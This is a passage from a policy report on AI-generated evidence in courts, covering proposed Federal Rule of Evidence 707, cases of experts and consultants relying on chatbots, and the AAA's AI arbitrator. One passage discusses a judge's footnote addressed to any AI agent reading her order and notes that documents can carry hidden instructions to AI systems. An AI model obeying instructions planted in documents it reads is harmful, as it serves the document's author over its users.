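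Others thought the rule premature. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers welcomed the committee's attention to the subject but urged a pause because the technology is changing so quickly (NACDL 2026). Slow rulemaking strengthens this argument. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, so a definition written now might be out of date before a judge could use it. But the delay is also a reason to start early, because if the committee waits until such evidence is common, courts will have to manage for years without a rule. The four requirements should also stay useful longer than the definition, because they don't depend on how a system works.

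Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, observed that, taken literally, the term includes even a computer printout (WLF, 2026). That exaggerates the problem, since the published rule covered only conclusions that would need an expert if a person gave them. But lawyers would have spent time arguing about the term, and the committee was right to change it. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions", which is better than the redraft's "artificial intelligence" because it describes what makes the evidence risky and doesn't require a judge to decide which programs count as AI.

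The same foundation (WLF) also argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, even though it is meant to keep such evidence out. WLF worries that lawyers would take a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert as a sign that they can do without one. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She told the committee that a judge today could admit a program's analysis through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny.

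Roth is right about the law, and a rule that adds requirements can't make a given piece of evidence easier to admit. But it could still encourage more lawyers to offer AI conclusions as evidence. The redraft addresses most of that risk by normally requiring an expert, and the committee says in the draft note that it does not intend to encourage parties to replace live experts with AI.

Some commenters disagreed about the standard itself. One hearing witness wanted separate requirements for machines, arguing that judges shouldn't have to translate rules about human experts into the language of models and algorithms. Capra objected that an expert who relied on AI would then face two standards, one for her testimony and another for the output behind it. The redraft keeps a single standard, and the draft note adds guidance for machines, which seems a sensible compromise.

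Proskauer also describes fears that expensive technical experts would give wealthy litigants an advantage. For example, a worker suing over unpaid wages might have an AI analysis of two years of time sheets but no money for an expert. The exception for validation studies could help her, because one public study can serve many cases. But if judges reserve the exception for truly exceptional circumstances, it will rarely help workers like her. According to Proskauer, the New York City Bar suggested using the existing rules on what parties must disclose before trial instead. That would give the other side more information, but it would not require a judge to exclude an unreliable result.

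Lawyers who deal with criminal trials argued that a rule was urgently needed. Nicole Owens, the federal defender in Idaho, told the committee that AI-generated evidence was already appearing in cases without an expert. She used Cellebrite, a company whose tools extract data from phones, to show where a rule should apply. An exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if police then feed the messages into an AI tool that infers who leads a drug ring, the tool is doing an expert's work. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar also considered the problem to be already present.

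This is the best argument for the rule, because a jury that trusts a bad inference can send someone to prison. The rule would still miss many of the people AI evidence affects. Most federal criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and police often use a facial recognition match only as a lead that the jury never hears about. But a defendant considering a plea would be in a stronger position if he knew a judge might exclude the match.

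### Why the rule stalled

In May, the committee kept Rule 707 under consideration and unanimously decided to continue the discussion in the autumn. Members agreed that the redraft was different enough to need another round of public comment, but they decided not to publish it yet. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above theirs, supported having AI specialists and practising lawyers examine it first. Members wanted help with the definition of AI and the ways a party could prove that a system is reliable. They also wanted to consider Rule 707 alongside a draft rule on fabricated audio and video, which raise a separate question of authenticity.

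That meeting took place in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes an opening panel on fabricated evidence that included staff from OpenAI and Meta. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, which suggests that the committee has neither approved Rule 707 nor formally abandoned it. The article lists the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI as obstacles.

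Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, already treats the 2025 proposal as a failure and suggests using the hearsay rule instead, according to the summary of his article reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If another person had told the officer the same thing, hearsay law would normally keep it out. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and let judges use the existing framework to decide which to admit.

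His proposal has the advantage of a clear starting point, since the officer's testimony would be inadmissible unless an exception applied. It would also use a rule that every trial judge knows. But many hearsay exceptions depend on reasons for trusting people. For instance, courts admit some statements made in shock because the speaker had little time to invent a lie, and that reasoning does not apply to a facial recognition program. Judges would probably rely more on the general exception for trustworthy statements. To apply it, they would need to know about error rates and testing, much as they would under Rule 707.

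For now, when an ordinary witness presents AI output, the opposing lawyer can object under Rule 701, which bars such witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. The party offering the output may reply that the opinion is the program's, not the witness's. The committee wanted to close this gap. A judge who is unsure can still hold a pretrial hearing and ask the draft note's questions about testing, records and access.

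### Ontario's narrower project

The committee that writes procedure for Ontario's civil courts is also drafting rules on AI evidence. Ontario's existing law on experts is stricter in one respect, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Mohan* (1994) that expert opinion must be necessary, whereas Rule 702 requires only that it help the jury. A party offering a similarity score for two paintings through an expert would therefore have to show that the court couldn't compare them properly without help.

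A civil rule would not cover the criminal cases that worry American defense lawyers most. Canada's federal Parliament legislates on criminal procedure and evidence, so federal statute and case law would still govern a facial recognition match in an Ontario robbery trial, whatever the province adopts for civil disputes.

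## Experts, consultants and lawyers who repeat AI output

The proposed Rule 707 deals with AI conclusions that reach a court without an expert. But experts, consultants who advise governments, and lawyers who argue cases also use chatbots. When one of them passes on a model's output, it carries a qualified person's name, so the judge or official has less reason to check it.

Four such cases came to light between 2024 and 2026. Only two involved output that was proved false. In the other two, an expert couldn't explain how he had used a chatbot, and a lawyer read out a chatbot's answers instead of making his own arguments. Neither gave the court the help it needed, even if the output was correct.

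### A damages estimate checked with Copilot

Michael Weber left a house on Cat Island, in the Bahamas, to a trust for his son Owen. The trustee, Michael's sister Susan, sold the house in 2022 for $485,000. Owen objected that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming a 2004 sale that left $250,000 to invest in a Vanguard index fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

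When Ranson testified, he couldn't remember what he had asked Copilot. He didn't know which sources it had used or how it arrived at its answer. He insisted that his field generally accepts such tools, but he couldn't name a publication to support this.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Jonathan Schopf of the Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, then tried Copilot himself. On a court computer, he asked what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answer was $949,070.97, which did not match Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

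Schopf thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. The answers differed by only about $2,800, or 0.3%, and two competent human experts could easily differ by more. The bigger problem is that three similar answers can all be wrong. Each of these answers implies growth of about 8.6% or 8.7% a year, which anyone could compare with the fund's published returns, but Schopf doesn't mention such a comparison in his judgment. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should verify them, but a chatbot's description of its own reliability is weak evidence either way.

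His better point was that nobody could retrace what Ranson had done. A court needs a damages expert to use a method that the other side can question. A lawyer can go through a spreadsheet line by line and ask why it leaves out fund fees and taxes, but she can't examine a prompt that the witness has forgotten.

Ranson's estimate would have failed even if he had not used Copilot. He started counting damages in 2004, although the trust did not own the house until 2008. His calculation ignored the actual sale, and because of the cost, he skipped the analysis he called the industry standard. Schopf had already rejected the testimony for these reasons before he addressed the use of AI, so his ruling on AI did not decide the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

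He held that a lawyer must disclose the use of AI before introducing evidence it generated. The evidence should then go through a Frye hearing, where New York courts test whether specialists generally accept a method. New York's highest court had approved DNA-analysis software after a Frye hearing where experts explained the formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles.

*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises Schopf for making a special rule for AI. It argues that experts already have to show their work, whether they use a spreadsheet or a chatbot, and that a reminder would have been enough. The post is right about the duty. A full hearing on every chatbot calculation would also cost more than many disputes are worth, when someone could redo the calculation in a spreadsheet. But Ranson plainly didn't think the ordinary duty required him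 to keep his prompt, so there is some value in spelling it out.

### Invented citations in a sworn declaration

Minnesota restricts spreading deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings) to injure a candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and state legislator Mary Franson challenged the law as a violation of free speech and asked a federal court to block it while the case continued. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded with sworn declarations from two professors, Jevin West and Jeff Hancock. Hancock, who directs Stanford's Social Media Lab, is an expert on AI and misinformation.

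Hancock's declaration cited two academic articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o to help with a first draft. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references later, including one to an article he had written himself, and didn't notice when the model replaced these placeholders with invented citations.

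The challengers' lawyers found the errors. Hancock admitted them but wrote, "I stand firmly behind each of the claims." His statement appears in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Acknowledgment of AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Declaration* (2024). Ellison asked to file a corrected declaration.

Judge Laura Provinzino refused to consider any of Hancock's testimony. Her January 2025 order, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Kohls v. Ellison*, accepts that he made an innocent mistake and that his claims may well be accurate. She excluded everything for three reasons:

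- Expert testimony has to be reliable, and the false citations had destroyed his credibility with her.
- He had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, which is supposed to make people careful. He normally checks the references in his academic articles with software, but he hadn't done so here.
- Fake sources waste the court's and the other side's time. Lawyers who cite them face serious consequences, and she saw no reason to treat an expert more gently.

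She did all this without applying the full Rule 702 test, since courts treat evidence less formally at this early stage.

The three bad citations justified rejecting the expert's original declaration, even if its statements were true. A judge who doesn't know the research on deepfakes can't assess most of his claims directly. She relies on him to have read the studies, and the citations let her and the other side check. Once it turned out that he hadn't looked at some of the studies he cited, she had reason to doubt how carefully he had checked the rest. That is a weaker reason to refuse a corrected declaration, which the challengers could have examined in full. The refusal makes more sense as a deterrent, because an expert who can always fix his citations after getting caught has little reason to check them beforehand.

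The exclusion did very little harm to Minnesota's case. Provinzino admitted West's declaration, which covered much of the same background. The state also kept its law in force. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), an appeals court agreed in February that Franson's 16-month wait before asking for an injunction was too long.

Excluding an expert can end a client's case. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, in which a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert in August because his report cited invented articles. Without him, the plaintiff didn't have enough evidence to continue and lost the case permanently. The plaintiff's lawyer had admitted helping to prepare the expert reports with two AI tools that she claimed not to understand.

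Provinzino also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. Ellison's lawyers hadn't known about the fake citations and might have discovered them by asking Hancock.

### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

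Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found false references in the published report and told the media, as BABL AI's *Deloitte to Refund Part of $290,000 Government Contract After AI Errors* recounts. A journalist then sent the department a list of errors. The emails and letters in the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, and in a second set of documents from the department, describe these among others:

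- two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote, one of them cited on five pages
- an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find
- a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, which Deloitte had used to support a point about software design
- a quotation from a federal judge about the government's duty to prove a debt, taken from paragraphs that don't exist in her order
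- a reference number for the same case that belongs to an unrelated migration case

The invented quotation was probably the most serious error, because it attributed a legal rule to a judge in a report on whether a government system was operating properly.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September 2025, included in the Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. The department had agreed in advance that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code, after the firm set out the risks and how it would manage them. At the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and "complete and format" the citations. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks". Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

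Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, requires research, because someone has to find the missing title or page number. A model may instead supply something plausible, as GPT-4o did with Hancock's placeholders.

Three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, department staff sent the firm a list of broken links in the footnotes, which they treated as formatting problems. After the news broke, they checked each reference and marked several as "unable to find". Checking a small random sample could have caught the problem earlier. If 14 of a report's 140 references are false, which is roughly the scale here, a client who looks up 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

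The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the reported price, and Deloitte agreed. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, said the department wanted the money back because the report had fallen short of professional standards and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had informed Rishniw's department of the cause of the errors. Rishniw disputed this, saying Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI.

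According to Region, a corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) went online on 3 October, just before a long weekend, with more than a dozen errors removed. The report maintains that the changes "in no way impact" its findings and recommendations.

That is believable for findings about the software, which Deloitte reached by examining code. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that confirmed the findings, so the department again had to take the firm's word. The department had also paid for conclusions drawn from evidence, and if Deloitte could remove a source without changing the recommendation beside it, that source had provided little support for the recommendation.

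The corrected report records the AI tool the department had approved for the code. Deloitte's letter listing its changes does not mention adding anything about the AI that completed the citations.

### Answers read from a phone

Darren Huffman sued his former employer, U.S. Steel, for disability discrimination and retaliation. At a hearing in East St. Louis, Illinois, on 12 November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel asked his lawyer, Tom Applewhite, a question. According to *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026), Applewhite asked for a moment to write notes into a "system" that "pulls up my record for me". She agreed, and he read most of his answer from the device.

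He did the same with her later questions, sometimes pausing for 20 to 30 seconds. When she asked whether he was using AI, he readily said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

On 30 November, Judge Rosenstengel objected that a lawyer had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" rather than just using it to search the record faster (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). She saw no sign that he had considered whether an answer was accurate or whether an argument served his client. A lawyer has to exercise his own judgment and understand the positions he takes.

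This is a good objection even if the chatbot was right every time. A judge asks questions at a hearing partly to test how strong a case is. A lawyer who knows the case may concede a weak point to protect a strong one, or notice that the judge has misunderstood a date. When Applewhite read from a screen, Rosenstengel learned what a model could generate from his files, and Huffman didn't have a lawyer deciding what to emphasise and what to concede.

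*Federal Judge Bans Lawyers From Using AI to Answer Questions in Court* (Agraz, 2026) reports that Applewhite told Reuters he had used AI responsibly and that it made him a "better attorney". His system worked offline and drew on ten years of legal records. Working offline largely addresses the confidentiality concern that Rosenstengel also raised in her new rules, but not her main complaint, because a private system can still be wrong and 20 seconds is too short to check its answers.

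Rosenstengel ruled against Huffman but did not punish Applewhite. She said the AI episode did not affect the ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026).

A US judge's new rule forbids lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI when they present an argument or during a trial. She wrote that the rule reflects what the court "previously thought went without saying", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026). Both groups may still use AI to prepare written submissions, for which they remain responsible.

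The rule is easy to enforce, because a judge can see a lawyer typing on a phone. But it is broader than her reasons support, because it bans both reading out AI arguments and using AI to search the record, even though she distinguished the two. A lawyer who uses AI to find page 212 of a deposition, and then reads that page to the court, has used it well. The ban may be hardest on people without lawyers, who have nobody beside them to find the page.

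Judge Rosenstengel added a footnote addressed to "any AI agent reading this order", according to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026). She asked that, if a user seems to want legal analysis during a hearing or trial, the agent warn them that courts generally frown on this and tell them to consult the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge in the case.

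The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing for Reason, thought it unclear whether the note would change any program's behaviour. There are good reasons to doubt it. A model can respond to the note only if the order is in its training data or turns up in a search or an uploaded file, and an offline system like Applewhite's might never receive it. The model would also have to infer that its user is in a courtroom. And a well-designed model should not follow every instruction it finds in a document, because some documents contain hidden instructions of the kind Quebec's courts warned about. The note could still be useful as information. If a lawyer asks a chatbot with web search what Rosenstengel allows, it may well find the order and answer correctly.

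### Exclusion, disclosure, refund and ban

| Case | What the decision-maker needed | How reliance on AI removed it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weber | A method that others could question | The expert couldn't reconstruct his check | Duty to disclose, then a hearing |
| Kohls | An expert's care in checking his sources | The model supplied sources he never opened | Exclusion of all his testimony |
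| Deloitte | Independent advice based on evidence, and candour about how the firm produced it | The model invented evidence, and the firm didn't tell its client about this use | Partial refund and a corrected report |
| Huffman | A lawyer's own judgment under questioning | The lawyer read out answers he hadn't assessed | Ban on AI in oral argument and at trial |

None of the professionals in the four cases reported the problem themselves. Opposing lawyers found Hancock's citations, Ranson's use of Copilot came out when he testified, and Rosenstengel saw the phone. Deloitte's work had no opposing party to check it, and the errors surfaced only because the department published the report and a specialist happened to read it. Governments commission a lot of advice that they never publish, so undetected errors are most likely there.

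A refund is the weakest deterrent of the four. If one in four such reports were discovered, a refund of 22% would cost a firm about 5.5% of its fees on average, which could be less than the cost of careful checking. Bad publicity probably worried Deloitte more. Exclusion deters much better, but it may penalize a client who did nothing wrong, as in Tacoma. A court can limit that harm by making the lawyer or expert pay the other side's costs and allowing one corrected report, at least when the error was innocent and there is time before trial.

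Of these responses, only disclosure can work before the damage is done, but it depends on good records. Without them, Ranson could have disclosed that he used Copilot, but not what he had asked it.

### New duties for experts and advisers

In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, published proposals in February 2026. Its interim report, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), considers whether lawyers and experts need new rules. The consultation closed on 14 April. The council would treat documents differently according to what the court needs from them:

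- For trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that AI did not generate the content.
- Expert witnesses would have to explain how they used AI in preparing their reports, according to Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*.
- For written arguments and statements of each side's case, no declaration would be necessary as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility, as Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* explains.

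Administrative uses such as transcription would need no declaration.

These distinctions make sense. A witness statement is valuable as a record of what the witness remembers, and a model has no memory of the accident. An expert can use any sound method, but the other side needs to know what it was. A written argument depends on law and evidence that the judge can look up, so its origin matters less. Under these proposals, Ranson and Hancock would both have had to describe their use of AI, which might have prompted Hancock to recheck his references.

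Australia has focused on contracts. Under a government plan for AI in the public service, new model clauses would make consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. Another clause would require transparency about that use. Deloitte's contract was under a standing panel of approved management advisers, and the Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (July 2026) has a section on providers' use of AI.

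Responsibility clauses help a department recover money, but Deloitte was already responsible for its report. Requiring transparency about AI use is more useful if the requirement covers late changes, because Deloitte consulted its client about the AI it planned to use and then used more at the end, when everyone was concentrating on the layout.

### The case for disclosed and checked use

Deloitte's project allows a rough comparison of disclosed and undisclosed AI use. For the code analysis, the firm described the tool and its risks, and the department assessed the proposal before agreeing. Nobody has reported errors in that work, whereas the undisclosed AI work on the citations and the court case contained errors. The comparison is weak evidence because Rudge could look up a book but couldn't inspect the code, so errors in the code analysis would have been much harder to find. Still, the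 department knew about the tool and could have asked someone to test it.

None of the judges thought professionals should avoid AI altogether. Provinzino wrote that she did not fault Hancock for using it in research. Rosenstengel still allows it for written work. The Civil Justice Council's working group calls AI "a positive development" if the interests of justice come first, according to the Law Gazette. A second calculation can catch a misplaced decimal, and an AI search through ten years of records may find a document that a lawyer working alone would miss. If AI makes expert help cheaper, clients with little money benefit most.

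Strict rules can also give experts a reason to hide their use of AI, just as Judge Neals's ban could give his staff one. If GPT-4o had happened to fill Hancock's gaps with real articles, nobody would have known that he hadn't opened them. Courts should therefore punish concealment and false content, and treat an honest description of AI use as an ordinary part of an expert's method.

Disclosing the use of AI does not verify its output, and a stock sentence such as "I used AI to assist with this report" gives a judge very little information. A useful statement would identify the tool and version, describe the task, attach the prompts and answers behind any important conclusion, and explain how the expert verified the answers. The checks can be simple. Ranson could have recalculated the fund's growth from its published returns, and Hancock and Deloitte could have opened every source they cited.

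Lawyers have little time to check AI output during oral argument. Before a hearing, a lawyer can ask a chatbot to suggest difficult questions, then work out the answers and look up the evidence himself. During the hearing, a judge could allow a search tool that only opens pages from the record, while the lawyer reads the page and makes the argument himself. If he needs longer to check something, he can ask to answer in writing the next day.

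## An AI arbitrator with human review

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. Courts enforce the resulting decision, called an award, and rarely review whether it was right.

Arbitration rests on the parties' agreement, so it is a good place to test whether their consent can justify relying on AI more heavily than a public court could defend. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, has offered a service in which an AI system drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it.

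### From filing to award

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a service that, at launch, took only two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without witnesses. The AAA had trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The AAA has since added commercial disputes. The system handles only claims for money, but the rules set no upper limit on the amount.

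The homeowner with the leaking roof could use it against his builder. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its description of the software, the case would go like this:

1. The homeowner files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If the builder refuses, the homeowner gets his money back, and any earlier agreement to use the AAA leads to an ordinary arbitration.
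2. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round.
3. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and authorities and builds a timeline. Both sides can correct the summaries of their own submissions and comment on the case summary for the arbitrator.
4. The system picks an arbitrator from the AAA's list. The AAA replaces her if a party objects that she is biased, for example.
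5. The system identifies the key issues and analyses them. The arbitrator edits the list of issues and gives feedback on the analysis.
6. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before she signs.

Letting the parties check the summaries is a real safeguard. A judge who reads only an AI summary may never learn what it left out, but the builder has a strong incentive to notice if the summary omits the photographs of blocked gutters.

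The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* confirms that the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. The system could therefore describe the photographs accurately but give them no weight, and only the arbitrator could object. The AAA could show both sides the draft and give them three days to comment. Many California trial judges already publish tentative rulings before a hearing, which gives the lawyers a similar chance to point out mistakes.

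Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision". The AI analyses the issues and drafts the result, so that phrase describes it better than the AAA's statement that it is mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool". The rules direct the arbitrator to be diligent and to review the draft, but do not expressly direct her to read the exhibits.

The software requires her to give feedback on the key issues, but the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 list a fault, now fixed, that let arbitrators move on to the sums of money before finishing that step. Another fault made the system's assistant give the same answer about different documents. Four known problems remained, and three could affect the arbitrator's review: the analysis of the key issues or the case summary may not appear, and a page of case highlights may wrongly indicate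 that the claimant filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relies on the highlights without opening the file could think that the homeowner had made no argument. The AAA did not report whether any of these faults had affected an award.

The system also chooses the person who will check its work, which is odd. Nothing suggests that it favours lenient reviewers, but choosing the reviewer at random from qualified arbitrators would remove the doubt.

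### The AAA's figures

The AAA says its system resolves cases 20–25% faster and at 35–45% lower cost. The AAA has not published how many cases the system has completed, how often arbitrators change its drafts, or any survey of users. *SB 574* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes remarks from the *Wall Street Journal* in which the AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said that requests flooded in after the launch.

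The speed and cost figures are weak evidence too. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, posted three weeks before the launch, already gave savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, and attributed them to "early testing". The AAA now calls much the same numbers early results. Either a year of real cases has closely matched the tests, or the AAA hasn't updated the figures.

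They also conflict with another AAA estimate. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that, according to the AAA, the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. That would be a reduction of 40–50%, while a reduction of 20–25% would leave the case at roughly 45–60 days.

The timetable in the rules allows even longer. The builder's response, three rounds of submissions and the award can take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time the parties need to check the summaries. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early. The parties spend most of the nine weeks writing their submissions, and a faster draft award doesn't shorten that time.

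Travers Smith, a law firm, suggests that parties would want to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA should publish how often arbitrators overturn the AI, although that number would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the AI's drafts were wrong. Suppose arbitrators change the outcome in 20 of 500 cases, always correctly. They would have caught most of the errors if 25 drafts were wrong, but would have signed 80 bad awards if 100 were wrong.

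An independent evaluator could tell these apart by giving a sample of the files to other arbitrators who have not seen the drafts. She could also plant errors in mock cases and count how many the reviewers catch, since people in experiments often missed errors in AI advice. To measure time and cost, she would need to find pairs of parties who had agreed to either process and randomly assign each pair to the AI system or to an ordinary documents-only arbitration. Otherwise the AI cases may be quicker because people with easy disputes choose the AI system. She should survey losers as well as winners, and report results separately for companies that use the system often and for people who use it once.

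Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* suggests that businesses might track challenges to awards. That would be a poor measure of the awards' quality, because a losing party has few grounds for a challenge.

### Claims that cost too much to bring

The best argument for the AI arbitrator is that many people with good claims can't afford to pursue them. The American Arbitration Association argues in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that disputes are often expensive because the process is hard to navigate, and that parties struggle to tell whether the cost is proportionate to the sum at stake.

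Suppose the homeowner has a 60% chance of winning and can't recover his fee, and that the AAA's saving of 35–45% applies to that fee. An ordinary arbitration would then cost him about $3,850 to $4,550, so his claim would have to be at least $6,400 to $7,600 to be worth bringing. With the AI arbitrator's $2,500 fee, the threshold falls to about $4,200 ($2,500 ÷ 0.6). The tool would make claims between those thresholds worth bringing, but a homeowner owed $3,000 would still be better off giving up or going to a small claims court, which usually charges far less. The access argument is stronger for a claim like a subcontractor's unpaid $30,000 invoice, which is too large for most small claims courts and too small to justify months of lawyers' fees.

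When nobody would otherwise bring a claim, an AI arbitrator should be compared with no decision at all. A homeowner may sensibly prefer an arbitrator that is right 90% of the time to a perfect judge he can't afford. The builder he is claiming against sees it differently, because a mistaken award against him takes money he would otherwise have kept.

The savings also depend on how little work the human does. In an online discussion at ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association for conflict resolution, Richard Ziegler pointed out that if models are unreliable, the arbitrator's review has to be thorough, which may leave little savings. The rules don't state the arbitrator's share of the $2,500. If she received $1,200 and her time was worth $400 an hour, she would have three hours, which is enough to review a short contract, some photographs and a few letters, but not 300 pages of invoices and site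 reports.

### Consent before and after a dispute

The parties' consent to the AI arbitrator is currently about as good as consent can be. Both sides choose it after the dispute has arisen, when they know what is at stake. An AAA officer said at a webinar described by Mayer Brown that "no one can force you to do it." Even a contract that names the AAA doesn't commit the parties to using the AI.

Voluntary consent can still favour the better-informed side. The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision. Dechert, a law firm, reports that the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the arbitrator. A large builder could run its disputes through the simulator and accept the AI arbitrator only for those it expects to win. A simulation based on one side's documents is an imperfect guide, but a company with 200 similar disputes will soon learn which arguments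 work, while the homeowner has only one dispute to learn from.

The larger danger is consent through a standard-form contract. The AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government, and Troutman expects businesses to experiment with contract clauses for AI-assisted arbitration. A person who clicks "I agree" to buy a game or start a job can't negotiate the clause and probably won't read it. US courts generally enforce arbitration agreements made this way. If the AAA ever accepted such a click as consent to the AI, the opt-in requirement would give people little protection.

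The AAA could prevent this by promising that consumers and workers will always choose after the dispute arises. Congress did something similar in 2022, when it allowed people who allege sexual harassment or assault to reject an arbitration clause they had signed earlier.

Consent matters more in arbitration because a bad award is hard to undo. Under the AAA's rules, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors in an award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, but it generally can't examine her reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to overturn an award.

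### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia tried to use the first of those grounds. He claimed that Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, had broken competition law and overcharged him by about $3,267. Under Steam's standard subscriber agreement, the dispute went to an AAA arbitrator, Michael Saydah, who heard it with 22 other people's claims over ten days in December 2024. Saydah ruled for Valve in January 2025. This was an ordinary arbitration, ten months before the AAA launched its AI system.

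LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. One of his three grounds was that Saydah had handed his job to AI. The evidence for this was circumstantial:

- Saydah had mentioned during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club.
- He wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief.
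- The award stated facts that nobody had put in evidence, such as that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with horror elements.
- A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI.

This doesn't prove much. A person can write 29 pages in 15 days, and ChatGPT's opinion of a paragraph's style is unreliable evidence of who wrote it. LaPaglia called the Roblox statement untrue, saying that Roblox is a children's game with no horror elements, but its users have made popular horror games. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes Valve's reply that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for citations fabricated with AI.

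LaPaglia's complaint about the facts from outside the record was stronger, because he had no chance to answer them. That is unfair whether Saydah got them from a chatbot, a magazine or his own memory.

The court never decided any of this. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Petition* of 9 December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California held that she had no jurisdiction. A federal court can hear such a challenge only if the petition itself raises a question of federal law, or if the parties come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake. The arbitrator had awarded LaPaglia nothing, and the competition claims behind the award didn't count toward jurisdiction. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June. Most people with small claims would face the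 same obstacle in federal court and have to go to a state court.

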